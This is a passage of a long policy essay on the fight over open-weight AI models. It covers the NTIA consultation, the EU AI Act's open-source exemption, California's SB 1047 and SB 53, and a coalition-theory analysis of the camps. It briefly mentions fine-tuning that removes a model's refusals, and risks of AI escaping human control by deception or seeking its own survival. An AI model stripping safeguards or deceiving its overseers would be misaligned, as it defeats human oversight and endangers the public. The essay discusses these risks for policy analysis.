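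They did not conclude that weights should stay private. Their 12 recommendations include an American open-weight initiative as well as a bar on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, according to Smalley's *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026). In September, Congress had advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Widder and colleagues' argument applies to states too, since governments would hardly compete to have their own companies give models away if doing so brought no influence.

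The US government considered banning open weights in 2026 and decided against it, as Mozilla notes. However, the leading closed models are American and the leading open ones are mostly Chinese, which is close to the outcome LeCun expected from regulation. Because this concentration happened without a ban, safety rules cannot be its main cause. Open weights have still made it easier for users to tolerate, because they can choose among several suppliers and keep the models they download.

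### The power to set the rules, and who lobbied for it

The documents give some support to LeCun's charge of lobbying. Altman suggested licences to the Senate in 2023, and by July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were both warning policymakers about open models.

Within a week of Altman's testimony, OpenAI published a proposal that would have exempted open-source projects below a high capability threshold from licences and audits. TIME reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had sent European officials a white paper in September 2022 arguing that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system. OpenAI thus asked for strict rules on future models and light ones on the models it was selling. That position is consistent with both a sincere fear of future models and a wish to protect its business.

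Companies that favored open weights lobbied as well. Meta collected signatures in support of its open approach in 2023, and many companies urged the US government not to restrict open weights in July 2026. An industry can also capture a regulator by persuading it to do nothing. AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* accuses the largest technology companies of "co-opting political processes" and tying their success to national dominance and government investment. A company can do this whether or not it publishes its weights.

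The House investigation offers mixed evidence for the charge of regulatory capture. The committees consulted American frontier developers and held closed-door meetings with industry, and the chairmen then recommended keeping those developers' Chinese competitors out of federal work. But the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), the statement that accompanied the findings, also objects to American companies having to choose between expensive or proprietary American models and cheap Chinese ones. A well-funded American open model would take customers from OpenAI and Anthropic too, so this objection does not serve the closed laboratories' commercial interests.

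How much a rule burdens small developers depends more on where it sets its threshold than on whether the people asking for it are greedy or sincere. President Biden's reporting threshold was 10²⁶ operations used in training. Epoch AI estimates that several leading open models of 2025 and early 2026, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, were trained with 4 to 6 × 10²⁴ operations, about a twentieth of the threshold. A rule with that threshold would not have burdened their developers.

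The threshold would also have missed models nearly as capable as GPT-5, and Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 itself fell below it. To cover such models, a regulator would have to lower the threshold, as MIRI recommended, and the rules would then apply to more open developers. LeCun's objection was weak against the thresholds that governments considered in 2023, but it gets stronger as training becomes more efficient. Testing models for particular dangerous abilities would avoid some of this difficulty if small developers could get the tests done cheaply, perhaps at public expense.

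Open weights have given the public little power over the rules. When Meta kept the weights of Muse Spark private in 2026, people who had built on Llama had no vote in the decision. Users have some indirect influence because they may leave a developer that treats them badly for another. This restrains prices and unpopular restrictions on use, but it does not help people who never chose the product, such as victims of an attack carried out with it or workers who lose their jobs to it.

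Seger and colleagues suggested ways to give such people a say. Companies or governments could ask citizens' assemblies, whose members are chosen by lot, to decide hard questions about release. A trust governed by a representative sample of the public could hold a "golden share" in a company, which outvotes all other shares. These arrangements would spread the power to set rules far more widely than letting people download the weights does, but a company would have to accept them or a government impose them. A company can adopt a milder option, such as becoming a public benefit corporation, without involving the public.

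A general ban on publishing capable models would probably concentrate power more than releases have done. Users could no longer refuse a large company's terms by switching to a cheaper alternative, and no existing institution would protect them as well. Restricting only models that tests show to be exceptionally dangerous would do much less harm, because people could still use all the others. LeCun's argument is strong against a general ban but rather weak against this narrower restriction.

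### Bengio's attempt to treat the risks together

In 2024, Bengio asked who would control very powerful AI and whether it could threaten democracy. His *National and International Security in an AGI Context* (2024) describes control of the technology as already "extraordinarily concentrated". His December 2025 essay, *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk*, connects this worry to misuse and names three kinds of catastrophe: destructive chaos caused by weak actors, concentration of power among strong ones, and loss of control to rogue AIs.

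Releasing the weights of a dangerous model is not a complete answer to the risks, because it takes some power from strong actors, such as governments and companies, but gives some to people who may want to kill as many others as they can. Withholding the weights leaves more power with the strong actors and less with those people. LeCun said little about the danger from weak actors, while people who argue only about terrorists tend to forget what a government or company might do with a model nobody else has.

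Bengio argues that the risks are global and that the most powerful AI should be managed as a global public good, for everyone's benefit rather than its owners'. This is the right aim if such AI is coming, but it is hard to see who would do it. An international body that controlled the most powerful models would hold more power than any company, so Howard's question about who watches the guardians would apply to it. The United States and China would also both have to give up an advantage, but the House chairmen describe AI as a contest between them.

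Public computing would serve both aims on a smaller scale. LAION and Bengio each called for a CERN for AI in 2023, and a Swiss public consortium has since trained a national model on public supercomputers and released its weights, data and code. With much more money, a public laboratory could train stronger models, publish the safe ones and let outside researchers study the others under supervision. This would spread some of the power to train models, which neither free weights from Meta nor safety rules for OpenAI can do.

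### What would settle the point

If LeCun is right, small open developers will leave the market when a safety rule takes effect, and large companies will gain their customers. Researchers could compare places with and without the rule, and ask developers that stop publishing why they stopped. They would need to separate the effect of compliance costs from the effects of chip costs and changes in commercial strategy like Meta's. If open developers left at the same rate everywhere, safety rules would not be the cause.

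Efforts by the leading companies to stop others from copying them will test Seger and colleagues' account. If American companies block the harvesting of their models' outputs and the lag behind them grows from a few months to years, then the spread of training ability since 2023 depended largely on copying. If the lag stays short, more organisations can build powerful AI than Seger and colleagues expected. The argument that restricting open weights concentrates power would then be weaker in one respect, because fewer people would depend on any particular release.

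An economist could test Widder and colleagues' argument by tracing what businesses spend on running open models and measuring how much of it goes to the large cloud companies, the chip makers and the firms that published the weights. Airbnb, for example, pays Alibaba nothing for Qwen, but running the model still requires paying for servers.

The strongest evidence would be a company publishing its best model while in the lead. Every open release that Raschka measured came from a developer that was behind at the time and so had a good reason to undercut its rivals by giving its model away. Nobody knows whether Moonshot or Alibaba would keep giving their models away after overtaking Anthropic.

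## What each side gave up in the legal fights of 2023 and 2024

The openness advocates and the catastrophic-risk groups could sign declarations without giving anything up, but they had to decide which demands to drop when they bargained over a US government consultation, the European Union's AI Act and a Californian bill called SB 1047. Their positions turned out to be fairly close in Washington and Brussels, but in California they could not agree on whether a developer should be held responsible for what other people do to its model.

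### The Commerce Department's consultation

President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 left the release of weights unrestricted and, as CSET noted, gave the Commerce Department 270 days to consult the public and report on the subject. The order covered "dual-use foundation models". The resulting report, NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), repeats the order's definition: general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that are very good, or could easily be made very good, at tasks that seriously threaten security or public health. The examples were helping non-experts obtain weapons of mass destruction, automating powerful cyberattacks, and escaping human control by deception. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards.

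NTIA asked for comments in February 2024 and received 332. Many openness advocates feared that the Commerce Department was preparing export controls, because Alan Estevez, the official in charge of such controls, had said in December 2023 that a team was working out what to do about large language models. Mozilla and the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a civil-liberties group, gathered 47 signatures for a joint letter, *Openness and Transparency in AI Provide Significant Benefits for Society* (2024). The signatories included 23 organisations, ranging from the National Fair Housing Alliance to the free-market R Street Institute. Kapoor and Narayanan also signed, as did Pineau, who listed her post at McGill University rather than her job at Meta.

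The signatories asked the government to act on evidence of marginal risk and to fit its remedies to each risk. They opposed "heavy-handed approaches" such as broad export controls, which they thought would hurt small firms and hinder safety testing. They also thought such controls might violate the First Amendment, since US courts had treated encryption source code as protected speech. That comparison is uncertain because one of those courts protected source code on the grounds that programmers use it to exchange ideas, and nobody can read a model's weights in the same way.

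The signatories conceded that openness is not always beneficial and may sometimes make the risks of AI worse. Mozilla (2024) was much blunter when it announced the letter, writing that leading AI companies had "a clear agenda to stifle competition" when they cited misuse as a reason for secrecy. The letter does not contain this charge, and some of the signatories might not have accepted it.

On the other side, the Center for AI Policy's *NTIA Comment on Foundation Models With Open Weights* (2024) recommended preventing the weights of high-risk models from becoming widely available. MIRI wanted regulators to audit developers and stop releases against the public interest. But it also described research that might one day make more releases acceptable. "Self-destructing" models are trained to be particularly hard to fine-tune for certain tasks. MIRI thought a more general version might make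 it safe to publish a model that had no dangerous abilities to begin with, but would not help with a model that already had them.

The biosecurity specialists asked for less than broad controls. In its *Response to NTIA RFC on Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security suggested only that the government consider whether "narrowly targeted" export controls on models with worrying biological abilities might be justified in the future. This was compatible with the position of Mozilla and CDT, which had objected to broad controls.

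Other comments did not follow the supposed division between the camps. The Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA's AI Open Model Weights RFC* summarises many of them. The Future Society, which later supported SB 1047, wanted risk categories and thresholds but warned that overly strict rules could concentrate the market. The software company Databricks was among the firmest supporters of release, saying that open weights should be allowed "even at the frontier level". EleutherAI called restrictions costly, with comparatively little benefit.

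On 30 July 2024, NTIA recommended that the government monitor open models but not restrict them for the time being. It found too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions were appropriate or that they never would be. It also thought a ban would stop people from gathering the missing evidence, slow safety research, and perhaps send talent and investment to countries with looser rules. If those countries kept publishing similar models, Americans would face the danger anyway. Some harms also fell outside the order, since people were making sexual images of children and of non-consenting adults with models far smaller than those it covered.

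NTIA did not accept every argument for release. It used the standard of marginal risk, but added that distributing another unsafe system is not wise just because others exist. It recommended that officials choose warning signs for each risk, set in advance the level at which they would consider acting, and list possible responses, including limits on access to weights. Officials could look to closed models for early warning, because open ones tend to match them within months or years. NTIA called this lag the "policymaking runway" and wanted the government to keep measuring it. It also wanted officials to decide which models developers should test before publishing the weights, and to compel audits where appropriate.

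Both sides got something they wanted. According to its fact sheet, NTIA (2024) advised against restricting "currently available systems", and the Open Technology Institute, which had signed the joint letter, welcomed the report in *NTIA's Report Rightly Recognizes Open Foundation Models' Importance to America's Economy* (2024). The catastrophic-risk groups got an official acknowledgement that some future weights might be too dangerous to publish, but not the burden of proof they wanted. MIRI thought developers should have to be confident that a release was safe, whereas NTIA's plan required the government to find that it was dangerous.

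NTIA admitted that this evidence might arrive only after somebody had released the model, and that the government could not yet monitor many of the risks or respond to them effectively. If open models match closed ones at hacking within four to seven months, officials also have very little time to notice a new ability, agree that it is dangerous and write a rule. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, less than six months after the report came out.

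### The European exemption for open models

In 2023, while European legislators were writing the binding rules of the AI Act, Creative Commons, EleutherAI, GitHub, Hugging Face, LAION and Open Future made a joint request in *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*. They asked for "proportional requirements" that took account of how open projects work, not a full exemption for open foundation models. GitHub's *How to get AI regulation right for open source* explains their fear that the Act would treat the work of individual developers and non-profit researchers as if it were a commercial product.

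France, Germany and Italy pushed to let the makers of generative models regulate themselves, apparently to help local start-ups, according to Coulter, Mukherjee and Foo. Two of those start-ups, France's Mistral and Germany's Aleph Alpha, had criticised the proposed rules. Late in the negotiations, legislators circulated a draft that exempted free and open-source licences, except in cases such as high-risk systems and banned uses. In the discussion under the Open Source Initiative's *Ensuring Open Source AI thrives under the EU's new AI rules*, an Initiative employee who used to work for the EU says he was responsible for creating the exemption for open-source AI.

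For general-purpose models, the exemption in the final Act is narrow. Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024), a law firm's guide, explains that it lifts only the duties to draw up technical documentation and to give information to companies that want to build the model into their own products. Open developers must still meet the other obligations, such as publishing a summary of the training content. The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk". Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* warns that developers of those models must meet every obligation, whether or not they publish the weights. As adopted in 2024, the Act presumes systemic risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations.

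The exemption stops there because it is about information. A developer that has published a model and described it openly has already given other companies much of what the two lifted duties would require it to share. But publishing a very capable model does not make it less dangerous, and under the Act's explanatory recitals an open licence is not enough to excuse such a model from the rules. The Act does not forbid publishing the model's weights, though the developer must assess and reduce the systemic risks, which is harder if it cannot withdraw the model.

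This was a sensible compromise. The governments that had wanted self-regulation accepted binding rules, and the groups that had asked for proportional treatment got it for most models but not the most powerful ones. The weakness of the compromise is its presumption based on computing power. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 used well below 10²⁵ operations, so the presumption would miss both, though the European Commission can also designate a model individually.

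The bargaining continued over the Code of Practice, which tells developers how they can comply. The Open Source Initiative found that open-source projects could not have complied with the first draft. The drafters had required developers to adopt an acceptable-use policy, but the Initiative's employee pointed out that this is practically unenforceable when people run a model on their own computers. He would have been content with an exemption for open-source models, but the third draft, published in March 2025, made the policy optional for everyone. A commenter expected the large closed companies to be extremely happy about this.

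The employee also complained that "a certain big tech company" had offered lawmakers a convenient definition of open-source AI, under which publishing the weights was enough. As Orrick notes, the Act does not define the term, so the Commission has some freedom to interpret it. The Initiative was therefore trying to keep companies that publish only their weights from getting an exemption meant for fuller openness, a dispute in which the catastrophic-risk groups took no part.

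### How SB 1047 affected open weights

Senator Scott Wiener of California introduced SB 1047 in early 2024, with the Center for AI Safety's political arm among its sponsors. By June, the bill covered new models only if training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million. The developer of such a model would have to write a safety plan, assess the model before using or releasing it, and withhold it if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or enable a "critical harm" (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2024). Critical harms included mass casualties from a biological weapon, and at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from serious crimes that the model committed on its own.

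The developer also had to be able to shut the model down completely. A developer cannot shut down a copy on someone else's computer, so a duty to switch off every copy would in effect have outlawed open release. Transformer reported that Wiener said he meant only models in the developer's possession and promised to clarify the text. By June the duty covered only copies "controlled by a developer", and the Assembly committee assured the open-source community that downloaded models would not contain a kill switch. This removed the objection, but if a published model turned out to be dangerous, the law would provide no way to deal with copies already in circulation.

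The duty concerning modified copies was harder to fix. The bill called these copies "derivatives" and included those with their safeguards removed. Anyone who fine-tuned a model heavily enough became the developer of the new version. Otherwise, the original developer had to provide "reasonable assurance" that neither its model nor any derivative posed an unreasonable risk. An earlier version of the bill, analysed by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, counted dangerous abilities even if they appeared only after fine-tuning.

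If Meta had published a covered model that refused to help with weapons, somebody would probably have removed the refusals, as Gopal's team had done with Llama 2 for about $200. Meta would have had to vouch for the altered version too. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* suggested that keeping the weights private might be the only way to comply. Some of the bill's supporters thought the bill should work that way.

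They had a reasonable case, because a person who wants help with a weapon will use a version without safeguards, and a safety assessment that ignores such versions is of little use. OpenAI accepted this in 2025, when it tested a malicious version of gpt-oss before releasing the model. The early bill also came close to a legal definition of marginal risk, the standard openness advocates had favoured. It treated an ability as hazardous only if the harm would be "significantly more difficult to cause" without access to the model.

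### The amendments of August 2024

On 8 August, EleutherAI, Hugging Face and Mozilla sent Wiener a joint letter, which Mozilla (2024) published. They supported his plan for CalCompute, a public computing facility, and asked for changes to the rest of his bill. A week later, a legislative committee accepted amendments from Anthropic and others that were partly meant to meet the needs of open-source developers, according to Silicon Republic's *California amends AI safety bill after Anthropic suggestions* (2024). Nathan Calvin described the amendments for the Center for AI Safety's political arm in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*.

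| Request of 8 August | Amendment of 15 August |
|---|---|
| Define "reasonable assurance" more clearly | Replaced it with "reasonable care", a common standard in liability law |
| Reconsider duties to certify outcomes and to specify sufficient tests, especially for modified copies | Removed the penalty of perjury, required developers to record tests before deployment instead of before training, and limited responsibility to harm that a developer caused or "materially enabled" |
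| Set clear rules for how the new regulator updates the computing thresholds | Abolished the new regulator, moved its main tasks to an existing agency, and permanently exempted anyone who spends less than $10 million on fine-tuning |
| Broaden the definition of open-source AI | No change in Calvin's overview |

The bill's supporters had given up a great deal. The state could now seek civil penalties only after a violation had caused harm or imminent danger. A university that spent less than $10 million on computing to adapt a giant model would have no duties under the bill. A developer would not be responsible for damage that a criminal could have done without its model.

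But the supporters still held developers to some responsibility for modified copies. If somebody removed a model's safeguards and used it to make a weapon they could not have made otherwise, a court could still ask whether the developer had taken reasonable care in publishing the model. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz explained in *SB 1047 Is Weakened* why supporters could hardly give way on this. Developers can easily add safeguards that are trivial to undo, so requiring only those would be very similar to having no rules for open models.

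Mozilla and its allies also expected start-ups and universities to pass the computing threshold before long, and wanted regulators to exempt more models as those models proved harmless. MIRI had asked for a threshold that fell as training became more efficient, which would cover more models. Both could be right about the technology, so a regulator needs a way to test which of the cheaper models are dangerous.

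### The opposition and the veto

The amendments won over few of the bill's prominent opponents. In a letter to the Speaker of the Assembly on 19 August, the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged the improvements but still saw "substantial problems" with how the bill was constructed. Business groups complained in a letter published by the trade association CCIA (2024) that the remaining liability risks would prevent anyone from open-sourcing large models. After the legislature passed the bill on 29 August, Mozilla's *Statement on SB 1047* (2024) asked Governor Gavin Newsom to consider the "serious harm" the bill might do to open source. The AI Alliance supported a veto and said the concerns it had raised in May remained.

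LexisNexis' *Controversial California AI safety bill* lists OpenAI, Google and Meta among the bill's critics, while Microsoft and Anthropic had neither formally opposed nor endorsed it. Hinton, Bengio and the Center for AI Safety supported the bill, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*.

Newsom (2024) vetoed the bill on 29 September. He objected that it regulated models by their size and cost, which could give the public a "false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model, and did not consider whether people used a system in high-risk settings or for critical decisions. He wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems can do. But he agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe, and thought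 the state might have to act alone.

Newsom's veto message did not mention open weights or open source. Andrew Ng nevertheless announced "We won!" in *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source* and wrote that open source had nearly taken a major blow. He was right about the outcome, but Newsom's reasons gave openness advocates little reason for comfort. Newsom objected that the bill covered only large models, and a law that also covered small, specialised ones would affect many more open developers than SB 1047. Senator Wiener complained in a statement from his office that Newsom had faulted the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far.

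Newsom's objection to the threshold looks stronger now than it did in 2024. By Epoch AI's estimates, some of the most capable open models of the following 18 months, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, fell below the bill's initial threshold, which was the same as the one in Biden's order. Opponents therefore also had less to fear from the bill than they thought.

### Why opponents did not settle

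One explanation for the continued opposition is a fixed principle that people who make a general-purpose tool should not answer for what others do with it. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face compared an open model to a word processor, whose maker cannot promise that nobody will use it to write a ransom note. They also wanted changes to the bill's "fundamental structure", and adjusting a few definitions would not achieve that.

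The amendments largely resolved the word-processor example, because a kidnapper can easily write a note by hand, so the program does not materially enable the crime. The same groups had also accepted some duties for open developers elsewhere. EleutherAI and Hugging Face had asked the EU for proportional requirements, and Surman had told the US Senate that the original developer may be the only one able to correct a model's faults. But the groups would not accept a requirement that developers vouch for copies they could not control.

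Distrust explains why reassuring amendments achieved so little. "Reasonable care" is a familiar phrase, but no court had decided what it requires of someone who publishes a powerful model's weights, and a jury would probably have to decide after a disaster. A cautious company might stop publishing even if it would have won the case. According to Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*, opponents ultimately feared that companies like Meta would close their models, leaving nothing for start-ups that could not afford to train their own. Mozilla had also distrusted the new regulator's discretion over the thresholds. The amendments abolished that regulator, yet Mozilla still opposed the bill, so distrust of officials cannot be the whole explanation.

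The commercial explanation is strongest for the large companies. OpenAI and Google kept their best models closed, so a commitment to open weights can hardly explain why they opposed the bill. It would have exposed them to audits and penalties. In the June version, the penalties could reach 10 per cent of a model's development cost, excluding labour, for a first violation and 30 per cent for later ones. Meta faced the same audits and penalties, as well as the problem of modified copies. The AI Alliance, which Meta helped to found, did not explain in its statement why the amendments failed to meet its concerns. In an earlier letter, quoted in Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024), its members had accepted that the bill was "not targeting open source development specifically".

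Money explains EleutherAI's position much less well. EleutherAI is a non-profit research group that had never trained a model costing anywhere near $100 million. It depended on other people's releases for some of its research, but so did Bengio's group, and Bengio supported the bill.

Commercial interest is enough to explain why OpenAI and Google opposed the bill. Mozilla and EleutherAI seem to have sincerely objected to liability for modified copies and distrusted how courts and companies would react. All the opponents also had a tactical reason to hold out. Newsom had not said whether he would sign the bill, so they could hope to defeat it without accepting any compromise. Their refusal to settle in August 2024 is therefore weak evidence that they could never have settled.

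The supporters could have run a better test by offering to drop all of the developer's responsibility for copies that other people had modified. If Mozilla had accepted and Meta had still refused, their motives would have been much easier to tell apart. The supporters never made that offer because it would have excused the developer in the case they feared most.

### Open weights in SB 53 and the RAISE Act

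Wiener tried again in 2025 with SB 53, which left out the part of SB 1047 that had caused the most trouble. *California lawmaker behind SB 1047 reignites push for mandated AI safety reports* explains that the new bill did not make developers liable for harms caused by their models. The bill's drafters also avoided burdening start-ups and researchers who use open models or fine-tune models from leading developers. They kept whistleblower protections and the plan for CalCompute, which Mozilla and its allies had praised in 2024.

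SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It requires large developers of the most capable models to publish safety frameworks explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, and to report serious incidents. Developers such as Meta may release their models' weights, but they must meet the same requirements if they do.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar main duties. It applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, who must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation. The revenue limit protects non-profits such as EleutherAI much more clearly than a computing threshold does, because they cannot exceed it through their own training runs.

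These laws give the catastrophic-risk groups some of the information they wanted and place little burden on small open developers. In exchange, the groups gave up the duty in SB 1047 that mattered most for open weights. If a criminal strips the safeguards from a published model and uses it in an attack, SB 53 gives the victims no new claim against the company that released the model.

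## Core values or negotiable positions?

Supporters of SB 1047 amended the bill in August 2024, dropping the penalty of perjury and the new regulator but keeping some responsibility for modified copies. Mozilla still opposed it. Each side may have been defending a value it would never compromise on, or a position it would have given up for a better offer. Political scientists have a theory about how to distinguish the two, which explains part of this dispute.

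### The advocacy coalition framework

Paul Sabatier and Hank Jenkins-Smith created the advocacy coalition framework in the 1980s to explain how public policy changes over ten years or more. They assumed that people enter politics to turn their beliefs into policy, and look for allies who share those beliefs. *The advocacy coalition framework* (Weible and Nohrstedt, 2012) defines a coalition as people who share the main beliefs about a policy and coordinate their behaviour to a significant degree. Officials, scientists, journalists, companies and charities can all belong to one.

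Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith ranked beliefs by how hard they are to change:

- Deep core beliefs are basic values and assumptions about the world, such as a view of human nature. The political scientist Paul Cairney, whom the online note *deep core beliefs* quotes, compares changing one to a "religious conversion".
- Policy core beliefs apply those values to one area of policy. An example is the belief that developers should be free to publish weights unless somebody shows that a release is dangerous.
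- Secondary beliefs concern the details, such as the size of a fine or the computing threshold above which a rule applies.

Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith expected people to give up secondary beliefs before admitting any weakness in their policy core. Two coalitions can therefore bargain much more easily over where to set a threshold than over whether to have one. Deep core beliefs hardly ever change, but they are so general that people who share them can still want different laws. Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith also expected the same people to stay on the same sides for about a decade when coalitions disagree about the policy core.

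They also expected leaders of cause-based groups to be less free to change their stated positions than leaders of groups with material interests. If they were right, Mozilla should find it harder to change its position than Meta.

Opponents sometimes negotiate. Weible and Nohrstedt list nine things that help, including trust, good leadership and a dispute about facts. The most important is a "hurting stalemate", in which both coalitions find the status quo unacceptable and have nowhere else to take their case. The opponents of SB 1047 were never in a hurting stalemate, because they were content for California to have no such law and could still ask Governor Newsom for a veto.

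The framework also includes the "devil shift", the tendency of people in a heated conflict to exaggerate their opponents' power and malice. They also remember their losses better than their gains. In this state of mind, they will see a concession as a trick.

As Jenkins-Smith and Weible (2025) note in *The Advocacy Coalition Framework*, scholars have criticised and revised the framework for three decades. The evidence for its predictions is mixed, with some studies finding stable coalitions and others finding that members defected. A study of Danish pharmacy policy found that opponents learned from each other about policy core beliefs, although Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith would have expected them to learn only about details.

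In practice, researchers often struggle to say which level a belief belongs to, and this can make the theory circular. If the only evidence that a belief is core is that the person refused to compromise on it, the belief cannot also explain the refusal. Researchers need other evidence, such as what the person does when the facts or incentives change.

The framework also works less well in new areas of policy. *Analyzing Beliefs and Coordination in Nascent Policy Subsystems* (Ingold, Wiedemann and colleagues, 2025) gives three signs of a new area: the issue has only just reached politicians, no policy yet deals with it, and nobody knows which level of government should handle it. Open weights showed all three signs in 2023, and by 2024 Washington, Brussels and Sacramento were all working on the issue at once. In such areas, Ingold and colleagues expect people's beliefs to be fluid and poorly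 connected. People may work together because they share an opponent or a material interest, forming what earlier researchers called "coalitions of convenience". The partnership of AI Now's Kak and Meta's LeCun on Mozilla's letter looks very much like one.

### Sorting the beliefs

With those cautions, the main beliefs in this dispute sort roughly as follows.

| Level | Openness advocates | Catastrophic-risk groups |
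|---|---|---|
| Deep core | A few companies should not control AI. Most people can be trusted with powerful tools. | A few companies should not control AI. Nobody should expose the public to a risk of mass death without its consent. |
| Policy core | Developers may publish weights unless somebody shows that the release adds serious danger. | Developers should withhold the weights of the most capable models until there is good reason to think them safe. |
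| Secondary | Exemptions for small developers, narrower duties for modified copies | The level of a threshold, who runs the tests, how a threshold changes over time |

The two sides largely share the belief about companies but disagree about which policy should follow from it. Their deep core beliefs differ most on how much to trust other people. Howard thought that most people, given full access to AI, would use it to protect one another. This is a view of human nature, which is Cairney's example of a deep core belief. Bengio replied that an attacker can choose the weapon and that a good owner may still have a badly behaved AI. But someone who trusts the public as much as Howard does could accept both points.

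The two sides are furthest apart on the policy core. MIRI wanted developers to be confident that a release was safe, while Narayanan and Kapoor wanted the people proposing restrictions to prove their case. The burden of proof that people choose depends heavily on how bad they expect the worst mistake to be, so this disagreement is less of a clash between the values of caution and liberty than it can seem. Few openness advocates, for example, would let a laboratory publish the recipe for a new pathogen and wait for a critic to prove harm.

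Forecasts about future AI don't fit well into any row of the table. LeCun's belief that AI takeover is a fantasy functions as a policy core belief, because it determines who his allies are and which laws he opposes, but he could give it up without changing any of his values. Researchers have mostly applied the framework to subjects such as water, energy and pollution, where there is something to measure, whereas this dispute is about machines that nobody has built yet. Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith expected opponents to learn least from each other where good data and accepted theory were missing, so people may hold a forecast like LeCun's as firmly as a value for years and then change it quickly.

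Scott Alexander changed his position on open AI because his forecast of the technology changed, while his values seem to have stayed the same. In a footnote to his August 2026 essay on Astral Codex Ten, he recalls objecting to OpenAI's original plan to be open, which he dates to 2016. He assumed then that powerful AI would consist of clever algorithms that could leak, so anyone with a copy could become a leading laboratory. He and other critics did not yet know how much training and computing power would matter. People who download a model today can use it but cannot easily improve on it, which he finds less frightening. He is now neutral about open weights, although he still fears superintelligence.

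Greenblatt's reasoning has the same structure. He fears a takeover at least as much as most people who want restrictions, but his estimate of how much open models contribute to safety research is enough to make him oppose restrictions.

### Who signed both statements

If the split was over deep values, hardly anyone should have been able to sign both sides' main declarations. These were the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, published in May 2023, and Mozilla's statement on openness, published about five months later.

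The two statements share very few prominent signatories. Mozilla displays 82 of its 1,821 signatories, and the Center for AI Safety lists 50 prominent people first. Only Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, is in both groups. Bruce Schneier, a well-known writer on computer security, is tenth on Mozilla's list and also signed the extinction statement. He soon wrote that he did not think AI would drive humanity extinct, though he thought its risks deserved serious attention.

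One would expect little overlap between the two lists of signatories even if everyone on them had the same values, because organisers usually begin with the people they know, and the Center for AI Safety and Mozilla knew different people. The Center's first 50 names include the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, while Mozilla's 82 include digital-rights campaigners, journalists and open-source programmers.

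LeCun could hardly have signed the extinction statement, because he thought the doomsday scenarios were preposterous. Hinton could hardly have endorsed the other letter's claim that public access makes technology safer, because he thought it was false for dangerous weights. Both would have been objecting to a claim about the world, and could have done so without rejecting the other's concern for human survival or for a fair distribution of power.

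Tang's two signatures show that a person can hold both concerns without contradiction, though not how many people do. Emad Mostaque also combined openness in practice with a public warning about extinction. His company, Stability AI, gave away an image model and joined the AI Alliance, and he signed the extinction statement. A count of people who signed both statements misses him because he is not among Mozilla's 82 signatories.

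### What divides AI experts

Severin Field's survey of 111 AI experts, published in 2025, also suggests that the main division is over how AI will behave. Field found two clusters of opinion, one that saw AI as a tool that people can control and another that saw it as an agent that they may not be able to control. LeCun and Bengio would have fallen into opposite clusters. Yet 78 per cent of all the experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

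Field also found that the least worried experts knew least about the ideas behind the worry. Only 21 per cent of the whole group had heard of "instrumental convergence", the argument that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. The link between knowledge and worry might exist because learning such arguments makes people worry, or equally because people who already worry read about them.

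In a study published in 2024, the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether discussion could close such a gap. It brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger from AI. The worried group, all specialists, put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent. The sceptical group, mostly people with excellent records in forecasting contests, put it at 0.12 per cent. After long discussion, neither group had moved far towards the other.

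The participants then looked for events before 2030 that ought to change their minds. They expected one of the best questions they found to close only about 5 per cent of the gap between the groups. The groups disagreed much more about how soon AI could be terrible for humanity than about whether it could. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30 per cent chance that AI would do humanity severe harm, and the worried group gave 40 per cent.

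This result suggests that even a factual dispute can be hard to settle. If intelligent people can argue for weeks and name almost nothing that could happen in the next few years to change their minds, they are holding their forecasts much as they would hold core beliefs.

In the earlier poll, experts split over banning open-source models usable for weapons of mass destruction. The danger was already part of the question, which suggests that they disagreed about more than facts. Some of those who opposed the ban may have thought that few people would build such weapons, or that a ban would fail. But some may have distrusted the government that would enforce it, or put a very high value on the freedom to publish.

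### Cooperation since 2024

Researchers from the two sides have found it easier to work together than to agree on a law. Mozilla and Columbia University held two meetings in 2024, called the Columbia Convenings. At the first, in New York in February, participants tried to define what openness means for AI. The second, in San Francisco in November, was about safety. More than 45 researchers, engineers and policy specialists produced a research agenda, a survey of tools for deploying open models safely, and a map of the filters that developers use to block harmful content. They concentrated on making released models safer, which both sides wanted, and did not settle which models a developer should withhold.

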